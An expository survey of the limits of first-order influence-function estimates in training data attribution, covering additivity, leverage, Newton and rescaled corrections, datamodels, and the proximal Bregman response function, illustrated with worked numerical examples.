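# Limits of first-order influence estimates for large and repeated changes to training data

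## What an influence score measures

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that studies which training data made a model behave as it does, and how the model would have behaved without that data. Developers use it to debug models and choose what to train on. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) adds a further use, which is crediting and paying the people who own the data. The direct method is to remove the data and train again. This works for a few examples and a small model, but retraining a large language model once for each document is impractical. An influence score is a substitute that takes much less compute. It estimates how the trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less.

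The idea of an influence score comes from statistics. A standard procedure is to omit one observation at a time, which gives it a weight of zero, and recompute an estimate. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, instead gave the observation slightly less weight than the others and studied the limit as the difference approached zero. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used the same kind of derivative to study how estimators respond to small disturbances. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into modern machine learning.

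### Data weights and the output of a run

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example, and training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, usually using a small batch of examples at a time. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it describes the loss's curvature. The loss rises quickly as the parameters move away from a minimum in a sharply curved direction, but they can move a long way in a flat direction without raising the loss much.

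Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, use a notation that keeps the data apart from everything else. Each of the n training examples has a data weight wᵢ, the number that multiplies its loss in training. A weight of 1 is normal, 0 is removal and 2 is double weight. The list of all the weights is w, and an ordinary run has w = 1, meaning a 1 for every example. The training procedure A turns w into the endpoint A(w), the parameters when training stops. The architecture, the optimiser and the learning rate all belong to A. A measurement φ then takes one number from the trained model, such as its loss on a test question. Together they make a single function from data weights to measured output:

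f(w) = φ(A(w))

If f were cheap to evaluate, attribution would be easy. A developer would set the weights of a data source to zero and look up the answer. But each new w costs a training run, so researchers settle for the slope of f at the weights actually used. That slope is the influence score of example i:

sᵢ = ∂f/∂wᵢ, taken at w = 1

The first-order approximation extends the slope in a straight line to a change of any size:

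f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σᵢ sᵢ(wᵢ − 1)

### The classical formula

When training ends at the minimum of the average loss, the slope has a closed form, and the derivation is short. At the minimum the gradients of all the examples cancel. Raise the weight of example i by a small amount ε and they no longer do: a remainder of (ε/n)∇ℓᵢ is left over, where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss. The parameters have to move until the curvature of the loss produces an equal and opposite gradient, which takes a step of −(ε/n)H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, with H the Hessian of the average training loss. Multiplying by the gradient of the measured output and dividing by ε gives

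sᵢ = −(1/n) ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

The factor ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i. It is small for an example that the model already fits well and can be large for an outlier. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a change in the parameters, and Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points. Where the rest of the data hardly constrains the parameters, even a small gradient produces a large change. The factor ∇φ picks out the part of that change that affects the measured output. If that output is a test loss, a negative score means that the example helps. Signs vary between papers, however. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) defines influence as the effect of removal, so helpful examples have positive scores.

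The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum of the loss, as *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) explains. It also requires the loss to have second derivatives and the Hessian to have an inverse. Koh and Liang meet these conditions by assuming a strictly convex training loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters has such a loss, but neural networks usually do not. Many different parameter settings of a network may fit the data equally well, which leaves the loss flat in some directions and the Hessian without an inverse, and developers normally stop training before the loss has settled. Researchers still put the final parameters into the formula, which *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*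 (2025) describes as typical.

The definition of sᵢ applies more broadly than the formula because it requires only that f have a derivative. Ilyas and Engstrom compute that derivative by working backward through every update of the training run, a method that does not depend on training reaching a minimum.

### Why the effects add up

Suppose a developer removes a set S of examples. Every weight in S falls from 1 to 0, and the first-order approximation reduces to a sum, which Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, write out as

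change in f ≈ −Σ sᵢ, over all i in S

First-order influence estimates assume that the effects of training examples add. This is convenient because one list of scores yields a prediction for every possible subset, but it is a strong assumption because it ignores interactions between examples. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) points out that expanding to first order in the weights is exactly equivalent to assuming that effects add.

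If a fact appears in three nearly identical documents, deleting one changes little because the model can still learn the fact from the other two. The three influence scores and their sum may therefore be close to zero, even though deleting all three documents could erase the fact from the model. Koh and colleagues warn of such clusters, and *GRASP* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for pretraining data, describes the additive form as brittle for collections with duplicates and clusters of similar documents.

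The sum also does not depend on the order of the examples. Jaeckel worked with statistics that are unchanged when the observations are reordered, and the classical formula has the same property. It uses only the endpoint of training, so an example gets the same score whether it appeared early or late in the run. A derivative taken back through the run does depend on when the example appeared, but the schedule is still part of A, so no choice of w can swap two batches.

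### Which changes to the data are changes of weight

Practical questions about training data concern finite interventions, and hardly ever the effect of counting a document 0.1% more. Data weights describe some of these interventions better than others.

| Finite intervention | Change in data weights | What the weights leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Removing examples or a whole source | 1 to 0 for each example | Any other data that would fill the gap in the batches |
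| Duplicating an example | 1 to 2 | The second copy's own place in the run |
| Inserting a new example | 0 to 1, with the example in the pool from the start | Where in the run it would appear |
| Rewriting an example | 1 to 0 for the old version, 0 to 1 for the new | Nothing, if the new version takes the old one's place |
| Training for extra epochs | None | The whole intervention, which changes A |

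When a model is trained to the minimum of its loss, duplicating an example has the same effect as doubling its weight. The two differ when the model is trained in batches. The update rule that Ilyas and Engstrom write down multiplies an example's gradient by its weight in whichever batches contain it, so a weight of 2 doubles the gradient at those steps. A duplicate would usually appear in a different batch, where its gradient would be computed with different model parameters.

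Influence scores can also estimate the effect of rewriting a training example. Koh and Liang treat a rewrite as moving weight from the old version to the new one, so the predicted effect is the difference between the two versions' scores. The versions need not resemble each other, which matters for text because it cannot be edited by an infinitely small amount. However, the weight moved has to be small, and a real rewrite moves all of the example's weight.

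Extra epochs show the mismatch most clearly. Repeating the entire dataset multiplies every example's weight by the same factor, which does not move the minimum of a plain average loss. Correspondingly, Jaeckel proved that if a statistic does not depend on the overall scale of the weights, its derivatives with respect to those weights sum to zero when all observations count equally. The classical estimate therefore predicts no change from another pass through all the data, which is correct for a model already at its minimum but wrong for one that is still learning.

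### Exact in the limit, useful at a distance

Influence scores are "valid for infinitesimal reweighting" in the sense that, when the weight of training example i changes from 1 to 1 + ε, the resulting change in f divided by ε approaches sᵢ as ε shrinks to zero. The error of the linear estimate εsᵢ therefore shrinks faster than ε. This limit does not establish how far from w = 1 the estimate remains accurate.

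For example, the average of ten numbers can be treated as a model with one parameter. If the average is 50 and one of the numbers is 100, Jaeckel's derivative for a weighted mean gives that number an influence score of (100 − 50)/10 = 5. This derivative is exact at the original weight of 1, so the errors below come from using it to extrapolate linearly. If the number is removed, the first-order approximation predicts a new average of 45, and the true value is 44.4. If its weight is doubled, the prediction is 55 and the true value is 54.5. At a weight of 10, the prediction is 95 and the true value is 73.7. At a weight of 100, the prediction is 545, although extra weight on that number cannot raise the average above 100.

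*A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) proves a general bound on the error in the predicted parameters for models that solve a smooth problem with an invertible Hessian. The paper measures the size of a reweighting by δ, a cap on how far it shifts the average gradient and the average curvature. The error is at most a constant times δ², so halving δ cuts the bound to a quarter. The bound holds only when δ is below a threshold, and both the threshold and the constant depend on the problem.

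Beyond that, experiments have to show how useful the estimate is. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits and picked the 500 with the largest predicted effects on one test image. They removed each in turn and retrained, and the predicted and actual changes matched closely. Removing an image takes its weight all the way from 1 to 0, but this is a small change for a model trained on 55,000 images. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested larger changes, again with logistic regression. They raised the weight of single examples by growing amounts and re-optimised each time, and the predicted ranking of examples moved further from the true one as the increase grew. They also compared the rankings from exact removal and exact upweighting. These diverged too, so the effect of removing an example and the effect of giving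 it more weight are, in general, different quantities.

### Counterfactual retraining and the linear datamodeling score

The reference for all such tests is counterfactual retraining, which means training again with the changed data and comparing the result with the original run. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because two runs on identical data end at different parameters if their starting values or data order differ. A researcher can hold every random choice fixed, as Ilyas and Engstrom do, to learn how one specific model would have changed, or average over many runs to learn how the training procedure responds in general.

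Park and colleagues turned retraining into a standard test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The researcher draws many equal-sized random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and predicts each model's output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the retrained models' actual outputs, averaged over test examples, so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. According to Park and colleagues, the test requires 100 to 500 trained models, which limits it to fairly small models.

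Training noise lowers the LDS even when the predictions are good. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured the ratio of the variance due to chance to the variance due to the choice of subset. It was 3.43 for a small image classifier, and 0.19 and 0.39 for two language tasks. At a ratio of 3.43, their formula for ordinary linear correlation implies that flawless predictions would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with one retraining per subset, and about 0.77 with five. A mediocre LDS may therefore result as much from noise in the retraining runs as from flaws in the method.

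A high LDS can also mislead, because LDS compares only ranks. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) observes that any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions leaves a rank correlation unchanged. If three deletions raise a loss by 1, 2 and 30, predictions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 get a perfect score. Koh and colleagues removed groups of up to a quarter of the training data from logistic regression models and found rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, even though the errors in size could be large. Ilyas and Engstrom found that two established methods for neural networks gave predictions of the wrong order of magnitude, and had to rescale them to plot them with the true losses. Accurate ranks are enough for a developer who wants to know which of ten sources matters most, but predicting whether deleting a source will bring a harmful behaviour below some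 threshold also requires accurate sizes.

The subsets in the LDS are also random. Koh and colleagues expect random removal to change the parameters little, even when the fraction removed is not negligible, whereas removing a coherent group can change them much more. A data source is a coherent group, so a good LDS on random subsets is only indirect evidence of what deleting a source would do.

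## Removing or adding many examples at a trained optimum

A convex model trained to its minimum is the simplest setting for studying how large a change to the data an influence score can accurately predict. The loss has a single lowest point, so retraining always ends at the same parameters, regardless of the optimiser or the order of the data. The classical formula gives the exact first-order effect of reweighting examples, so any error in its estimate comes from the size of the change to the data.

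### What the straight line leaves out

Koh and colleagues treat the removal of a set S of k examples as a path along which all their weights fall together, so that at point t each of them equals 1 − t. Let q(t) be the measured output of the model that minimises the loss at those weights. The true effect of removal is q(1) − q(0), and Taylor's theorem expands it as

q(1) − q(0) = q′(0) + ½q″(0) + ⅙q‴(0) + …

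The first-order approximation keeps q′(0), which equals −Σ sᵢ, and drops everything after it. The second-order term is a double sum over the set:

½q″(0) = ½ ΣᵢΣⱼ ∂²f/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ, over all i and j in S

Of the entries in the second-order term, k pair an example with itself and the other k(k − 1) pair two different examples. A set of 10 examples has 90 entries for different examples and a set of 1,000 has 999,000, so a sum of scores can be badly wrong even when each score is nearly perfect for its own example. If the entries have similar sizes and the same sign, doubling the set doubles the first-order term and quadruples the second-order term.

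The total error, including all higher-order terms, equals the integral of (1 − t)q″(t) from t = 0 to t = 1. It therefore depends on how sharply the output curves along the entire path, including near full removal, where the derivatives at the starting point may give little information about the curve.

### The mean of ten numbers

The earlier example of averaging ten numbers is simple enough that we can calculate the error exactly. Suppose nine of the numbers are 0 and one is 1, and the model is their mean, which minimises the total squared distance to the data. If the 1 has weight w, the mean is w/(9 + w). The slope of the mean with respect to w is 9/(9 + w)², so the influence score of the 1 is 0.09 at w = 1.

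| Weight of the 1 | Predicted mean | Actual mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (removed) | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1 (normal) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 1.81 | 0.69 |

Removal changes the mean by 0.10, but the influence score predicts a change of 0.09, which is 10% too low. At a weight of 20, the predicted mean falls outside the range of the data.

Leverage explains both errors. It is the share of the curvature in an example's own direction that the example itself supplies. All ten numbers contribute equally to the curvature of the loss, so each has a leverage h of 0.1. Changing the weight of the 1 by an amount u does two things. It changes the pull of that number on the mean, in proportion to u, and it multiplies the total curvature by 1 + hu. The influence formula includes the change in pull but still divides by the old curvature. Dividing by the new curvature gives the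 exact answer:

actual change = u·s / (1 + h·u)

For removal, u is −1 and the change is −0.09/0.9 = −0.10. For a weight of 20, u is 19 and the change is 1.71/2.9 = 0.59, which takes the mean from 0.10 to 0.69. The score underestimates how far the parameters move when an example is removed, because removal makes the loss flatter, and overestimates how far they move when weight is added, because added weight makes the loss steeper.

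The same formula holds for the predictions of a linear regression fitted by least squares. An example with features x has leverage xᵀH⁻¹x, where H is now the Hessian of the total loss. Without a penalty on large parameters, the leverages sum to the number of parameters. A regression with 100 parameters and 100,000 examples therefore has an average leverage of 0.001, and the predicted effect of removing a typical example is off by about 0.1%. With 200 examples, the average leverage is 0.5, and the true effect of removing a typical example is twice the predicted effect.

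Adding more Taylor terms helps with removal but can make large additions worse. For removal the terms are 0.09, 0.009, 0.0009 and so on, which add up to 0.10. For a weight of 20 each term is 1.9 times the size of the one before, with alternating signs, so the series never settles, and stopping after the second-order term predicts a mean of −1.44. (Giving an example a weight of 20 in a loss minimised to the end is also different from making 20 updates on it during training, a case that comes later.)

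### Large groups in logistic regression

Logistic regression is convex, but its curvature changes with the parameters, so no formula gives the exact error, and Koh and colleagues measured it by retraining. They used five datasets of 1,800 to 55,000 training examples: hospital readmissions, spam emails, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. For nearly every dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each with 0.25% to 25% of the training data, and retrained the model once without each group.

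The researchers chose groups to make influence scores fail. Some groups had similar values of one feature, or came from one cluster of features or of gradients. Others were random draws from a single class, or examples that all had large influence scores of the same sign for one test example. Random draws from the whole dataset were the mild case. They then compared predicted and actual changes in the model's prediction on a test example, its loss on that example, and its loss on the removed group.

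These groups produced the rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 mentioned earlier. The predicted effect usually had the right sign but was too small, as in the example of the mean. Stronger penalties on large parameters reduced the error and raised the correlation. This is consistent with the leverage explanation, because a penalty adds curvature that remains when examples are deleted.

The results were similar for two sets of naturally occurring groups. In the chemical and disease data, 28 hand-written rules had labelled the examples. When each rule's examples were removed, the predicted changes in overall test loss ranked the rules in the same order as the actual changes. In a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs from 380 paid writers, the rank correlations between the predicted and actual effects of removing one writer's work were between 0.77 and 0.86.

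The one exception to this underestimation came when the output was test loss and the scores predicted that removal would lower it. The true improvement was then often smaller than predicted. Loss curves upward, so a first-order estimate, which follows the tangent line, falls below the true loss. In the example of the mean, the squared error on a test point at 0 is 0.1², or 0.01. Removing the 1 brings the mean and the error to 0, so the error falls by 0.01. The influence score predicts a fall of 0.018, which would make the squared error negative.

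Koh and colleagues expect the opposite bias for added groups, with influence scores overestimating the effect. They report no experiment that tests this, but it follows from the curvature that new examples add.

The high rank correlations are harder to explain than the bias. Removing any k of n numbers from a mean changes it by exactly n/(n − k) times the predicted amount, so the scores rank groups of equal size perfectly. This is because every number has the same leverage. Examples in real datasets need not have equal leverage, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why the scores ranked groups so much better on their datasets than their theory guaranteed.

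### The Newton approximation

Most of the error in these experiments came from using old curvature. The Newton approximation, which statisticians have applied to logistic regression since 1981, replaces it. Where the influence formula multiplies the removed examples' gradients by the inverse Hessian of the full training loss, the Newton approximation uses the Hessian of the data that remain:

change in parameters ≈ (H − H_S)⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓᵢ, over all i in S

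H_S is the removed examples' contribution to the total Hessian. In the example of the mean, the data point 1 has a gradient of −0.9. Dividing by the old curvature of 10 gives −0.09, while dividing by the remaining curvature of 9 gives the correct −0.10. The approximation is exact for any quadratic loss. For logistic regression it is inexact because it uses the curvature at the old parameters, but Koh and colleagues found it very close to retraining on most of the datasets they checked, with somewhat larger errors on the hospital data.

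Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked out how the two errors grow. They analysed logistic regression with n examples, d parameters and k removals, for normally distributed features and for k and d well below √n. When the removed examples are random, the distance between the Newton estimate and the retrained parameters grows in proportion to kd/n², apart from logarithmic factors. The distance between the influence estimate and the Newton estimate grows in proportion to

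(k^{3/2}d^{1/2} + k^{1/2}d^{3/2}) / n²

Dividing one by the other gives √(k/d) + √(d/k), so the advantage of the Newton approximation is smallest when the number of removals is close to the number of parameters. If there are 100 times as many parameters as removals, or the reverse, its error is smaller by a factor of about ten. But for the worst possible choice of k examples, both quantities grow as k²/n² once k is well above d, and the analysis no longer shows a clear advantage for the Newton approximation.

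The price is a new matrix inverse for every group. Effects also stop adding, so one list of scores no longer covers every subset.

### Copies of one example

For identical copies the Newton approximation reduces to a short formula. Koh and colleagues derive it for classifiers with two classes, taking the model's linear prediction as the measured output. If the removed set consists of k copies of one example, each with leverage h, then

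Newton estimate = influence estimate / (1 − k·h)

Copies of an example have the same direction, so their leverages add. Suppose the ten numbers are five 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 0.5. Each 1 has a score of 0.05, so the predicted drop in the mean from removing all five is 0.25. Their combined leverage is 0.5, and dividing the predicted drop by 1 − 0.5 gives the true drop of 0.50.

The correction becomes very large when the copies supply nearly all the curvature in their direction. If the three near-identical documents in the earlier example supply 99% of it, the sum of their scores is too small by a factor of about 100. With a penalty on large parameters, this factor cannot exceed 1 + σ/λ, where σ is the largest curvature of the data in any direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. In practice λ is often small, so the limit is too loose to be of much use.

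### When ranks and signs fail

The copies formula also shows how first-order scores can rank groups incorrectly. Suppose group A has a predicted effect of 1.0 and a combined leverage of 0.1, while group B has a predicted effect of 0.5 and a combined leverage of 0.8. The corrected effects are 1.1 and 2.5, so group B has the larger effect despite its smaller score. Koh and colleagues built a dataset of this kind from repeated points on two perpendicular axes, varying the points' distances from the origin to set the leverage on each axis independently. The scores still underestimated the effects throughout, but they no longer tracked the Newton estimates.

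The influence formula can predict the wrong sign when a group contains different kinds of examples. Removing such a group can reduce the loss's curvature in one direction and leave it unchanged in another, which changes the direction of the estimated parameter change as well as its size. Suppose the formula predicts a change of +1.0 in one parameter and −0.6 in another, and the measured output is their sum, so the predicted effect is +0.4. If the group supplied half the curvature in the second direction and none in the first, the Newton estimate of the second change doubles to −1.2, and the estimated effect becomes −0.2.

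Koh and colleagues produced this reversal with 120 training points in 60 dimensions. They searched all pairs of points for those where the two methods differed most in the direction of the parameter change, then solved for a test point that exposed the difference. The construction is adversarial, and both counterexamples compare influence scores with the Newton approximation instead of with retraining. The counterexamples show that influence scores do not always give good rankings, but not how often rankings fail on ordinary data.

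Adding up the effects of removing single examples can pick the wrong group even when each effect is exact. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows this for linear regression, where adjusting each influence score for the example's leverage gives the exact effect of removing that example. The sum can be wrong for a group because examples also have cross-leverage, which means one example supplies part of the curvature in another's direction. In one illustration, two points with large errors have the greatest individual effects, but the most influential pair is two other points with high leverage. Ranking by exact individual effects provably finds the most influential set when every cross-leverage is zero, but can fail if even one is nonzero.

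*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) likewise reports that in every failure it found with several outliers, the outliers had extremely high leverage. An example's leverage limits how large its cross-leverages can be, so low leverage is reassuring, and a developer can compute it before trusting a sum of influence estimates.

### Corrections and what each one buys

*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) adds the second-order term of the expansion. It also keeps the total weight of the data constant, so reducing the weight of a group raises the weight of everything else. If the group is a fraction p of the data, this multiplies the usual estimate by 1/(1 − p). The second-order term depends on how the group's average curvature differs from that of the whole dataset, and is zero when the two are equal. They are equal for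 the mean, so only the factor changes the estimate, from 0.09 to 0.10.

They tested the method on logistic regression with groups of 1.6% to 60% of the data, mostly for a test example that the model had misclassified. On handwritten digits, when they removed random groups of more than 36% of the data, the second-order estimates' correlation with retraining was almost always at least 40% higher than that of first-order estimates. For groups from a single class, the gain was at least 15% at every size. The factor 1/(1 − p) is the same for all groups of one size, so it cannot change their correlation, and these gains must come from the curvature term. In a small neural network, however, neither the first-order nor the second-order estimates correlated significantly with retraining. Accounting better for group size cannot make the formula accurate when its other assumptions fail. Even the derivatives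 that Ilyas and Engstrom take through a whole training run predict less well as the removed fraction grows.

A cheaper correction keeps one score per example. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, divide each score by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the leverage of that example, and then add the results as usual. In logistic regression the leverage is

hᵢ = ŷᵢ(1 − ŷᵢ) xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ

where ŷᵢ is the predicted probability. An example that the model classifies with near certainty has little leverage, because the loss is almost flat there. Computing the leverages added a negligible amount of time in their experiments.

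The correction matters most when a model has many parameters relative to the amount of training data, because average leverage is then high. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested it on five datasets of images, emails and sounds, removing 0.1% to 5% of the examples at a time. The rescaled predictions were close to the results of retraining, while ordinary influence scores were typically too small. On film reviews with 512 features, the two methods agreed when the training set was large, but only the rescaled scores stayed accurate as it shrank. They also added a photograph of a car labeled "truck" to a training set. Ordinary scores underestimated the effect of removing it, which is a weakness when they are used to find planted data.

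Rescaling corrects each example's effect separately and ignores cross-leverage. Its guarantee requires different examples to have nearly perpendicular gradients, which is plausible for random examples in many dimensions but false for near-duplicates. Rescaling is also inaccurate for large random removals, because many small overlaps add up. Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore multiply the rescaled sum by a second factor, n/(n − k). On synthetic data and film reviews, this doubly rescaled estimate was substantially more accurate than both the ordinary and the singly rescaled estimates, especially when they removed many examples.

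*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the first-order estimate of how the parameters move, and instead corrects for the curvature of the measured output along that movement. For the squared error on a test point at 0, the correction adds 0.09² = 0.0081 to the predicted change of −0.018, giving −0.0099, very close to the true −0.0100. If the measured output is the mean itself, it has no curvature, so the prediction stays at 0.09.

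The added term is a sum over pairs of examples, and a pair contributes positively when both examples push the model in similar directions. For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues prove that adding two similar examples with the same label brings diminishing returns, while two similar examples with different labels help more together than the sum of their separate scores. They compared the estimate with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network, using groups of similar examples. The estimate had the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six, with gains of up to 0.67 over first-order scores. Also including the second-order term of Basu and colleagues either made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially.

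Redundancy among similar examples also matters when choosing data to add. Heo and colleagues selected about 5% of a pool of 270,000 instruction-following examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, then measured its performance on seven tasks. The average score was 57.3 when they chose the examples with the best individual scores, 63.0 when they chose at random, and 66.9 when they included the pairwise term. They could see the cause on small image datasets, where the examples with the best individual scores came from only a few classes.

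The two versions of the mean show which error each method repairs. In both, the measured output is the mean itself.

| Estimate | Removing the only 1 (true effect 0.10) | Removing five 1s out of ten numbers (true effect 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of influence scores | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Newton approximation | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Second-order group influence | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Rescaled influence | 0.10 | 0.28 |
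| Doubly rescaled influence | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Interaction-aware influence | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The rescaled scores are exact when one number is removed, but they correct little of the error when five identical numbers are removed. The second factor overshoots slightly because there are only ten numbers.

A group's total can also be small because large effects cancel. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, found that the sum of a group's scores tended to have a larger error when the individual scores varied more. They used the curvature of the removed examples to correct the sum, first by rescaling it as a whole, then by splitting the group into two clusters and reweighting each cluster's contribution. They tested both corrections on random groups of 30% of the dog and fish photographs, using R², which measures agreement in size as well as order. Rescaling the whole sum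 improved on the plain sum, and reweighting two clusters raised R² further, from 0.89 to 0.95. The plain sum had already ranked the groups well. They compared the estimates with the solution of a related optimisation problem that penalises movement away from the trained model, rather than with the results of retraining, so the experiment tests the curvature correction more directly than it tests predictions about deleted data.

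### Fitting a line to finite removals

All these corrections start from a derivative at full weight. A datamodel, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts from finite removals. As in the test for the LDS, the researcher trains models on many random subsets of the data, here keeping every example with probability p, and records an output. A linear regression then predicts that output from the list of examples present:

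output ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is 1 if example i is present and 0 if not

An influence score is the slope of a tangent at one point, while a coefficient θᵢ comes from a line fitted to the results of actual deletions. If the only choice is whether to include the 1 in the mean of ten numbers, the fitted coefficient is 0.10, with no error. In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) prove that without a penalty on the coefficients, the best θᵢ is the average effect of adding example i to a random subset of the others. The approach doesn't need a Hessian or a convex loss, but it takes a lot of computation. According to Saunshi and colleagues, the original work trained around a million models.

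A datamodel also adds up one term per example, so it cannot represent interactions either. Saunshi and colleagues use harmonic analysis to measure what it leaves out. This method splits a function of many yes-or-no choices, here whether to include each example, into a constant, one part for each example, one for each pair, one for each triple, and so on. The best datamodel captures the constant and the single-example parts exactly, and its average squared error equals the total squared size of the remaining parts. The effect of deleting a group equals the sum of its members' average effects plus contributions from every pair, triple and larger combination inside the group.

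Those contributions can dominate. Saunshi and colleagues consider a model that answers a test question correctly only if more than half of a set of related examples are in the training data. Suppose there are 20 related examples and each is present with probability 0.9. Adding or removing one example changes the answer only when exactly 10 of the other 19 are present, which happens about three times in 100,000. The average effects of ten examples therefore add up to about 0.0003. But deleting all ten leaves at most ten, so the probability of a correct answer falls from nearly 1 to 0, over 3,000 times the sum. With 40 related examples and 20 deletions, the group effect is about 60 million times the sum. This ratio grows exponentially with the size of the group.

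Measuring a different output can remove this gap. Saunshi and colleagues also consider a smoother model, in which the probability of a correct answer rises along an S-shaped curve with the number of related examples. The probability levels off near 1, so the first few deletions hardly change it. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. Each related example raises the log-odds by the same amount, so effects on the log-odds add exactly, even where effects on the probability do not. The original datamodels predicted a closely related quantity, which may be one reason they worked so well.

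Saunshi and colleagues then estimated how much of a neural network's output a linear fit misses, using a method that does not become more demanding as the number of training examples grows. For almost half of 1,000 test examples, the fit missed less than a tenth of the output's squared size. It was good for examples that the networks got confidently right or confidently wrong, and much worse for those near the boundary between two answers.

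## Which counterfactual the influence formula answers in a neural network

When the training loss has a single minimum both before and after a deletion, any difference between the influence estimate and the result of full retraining is an error in the estimate. A neural network has no single retrained model to compare with, because the result depends on the random initial weights, the order of the batches and when the developer stops training. An influence score may therefore disagree with a particular retraining run because the change to the data is too large for a linear approximation to be accurate, or because the score estimates the result of a different procedure.

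Li and colleagues call a difference in procedure a specification mismatch, and show that it can greatly change rankings even in logistic regression, where the minimum is unique. Starting from a model fully trained on images of clothing, they ranked training examples by the effect of one gradient step on each, and again by the effect of complete re-optimisation, estimated with the inverse Hessian. The two rankings were nearly uncorrelated, but neither is wrong, because they measure the effects of different procedures.

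### Starting again or training onward

Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. One training example has zero loss when a + b = 1, and a second has zero loss when a = 1. Training on both leads to a = 1 and b = 0. If a developer deletes the second example and retrains from 0, a and b rise together until each is 0.5. If the developer instead continues training from the old parameters, they stay at a = 1 and b = 0 because they already satisfy a + b = 1.

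The influence score of the deleted example is also zero, because the trained model fits it perfectly and its gradient there is zero. Yet the example has a leverage of 1, since it supplies all the curvature in its own direction. As long as its weight is above zero, the minimum stays at a = 1 and b = 0. The change appears only when the weight reaches zero and the loss becomes flat in one direction.

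*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) calls retraining from the original starting parameters a cold start and continuing to train the finished model a warm start. In a network whose loss has many minima, the two can reach parameters that are far apart.

Early stopping causes a different mismatch. In the earlier example of estimating the mean of nine 0s and one 1, suppose training starts at 0 and stops at 0.05, halfway to the minimum. Deleting the 1 and continuing training lowers the estimate by 0.05, to 0. But continuing with the 1 included would have raised it to 0.10, so the deletion lowers the final estimate by 0.10. Comparing the continued model with the early-stopped one mixes the effect of the deletion with the effect of extra training, which Bae and colleagues regard as a nuisance.

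### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues looked for a procedure with a result that influence scores do predict. They took warm-start training, which begins from the trained parameters θˢ, and modified it in two ways.

The first step is to add a penalty for moving the parameters away from θˢ, (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖², to the loss. Researchers already do the equivalent when they add a small number λ to the Hessian to make it invertible, a step known as damping. The penalty also picks out a single solution where the loss is flat.

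They then replaced the training loss with a penalty for changing the model's predictions. For each training example j, the penalty is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex function rises above its tangent line:

Dⱼ(θ) = L(y, t) − L(yˢ, t) − ∇L(yˢ, t)ᵀ(y − yˢ)

Here L is the loss as a function of the prediction, t is the correct answer, y is the new prediction and yˢ is the trained model's prediction. For the squared error (y − t)², the divergence is (y − yˢ)². If the correct answer is 10 and the trained model predicts 7, minimising the squared error moves the prediction towards 10, while minimising the divergence keeps it at 7. For the cross-entropy loss that language models use, minimising the divergence is equivalent to training with the trained model's predicted probabilities as labels.

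The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) combines both penalties with a change u in the data weight of example i:

θ(u) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σⱼ Dⱼ(θ) + (u/n) ℓᵢ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

For removal, u is again −1. When u = 0, the trained parameters are already the minimum, even if training stopped early. The derivative with respect to u at that point is

−(1/n)(G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

This is the classical formula with G + λI in place of the Hessian. G is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which keeps the curvature of the loss but treats the network's predictions as linear in its parameters. G never has negative curvature, so adding λI guarantees an inverse. Researchers used this matrix as a convenient substitute for the Hessian before Bae and colleagues gave it this interpretation. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses influence scores to choose data for adjusting a model's internal activations,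 treats the damped formula as exact for the PBRF. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the PBRF as a way to avoid the classical formula's unrealistic assumptions.

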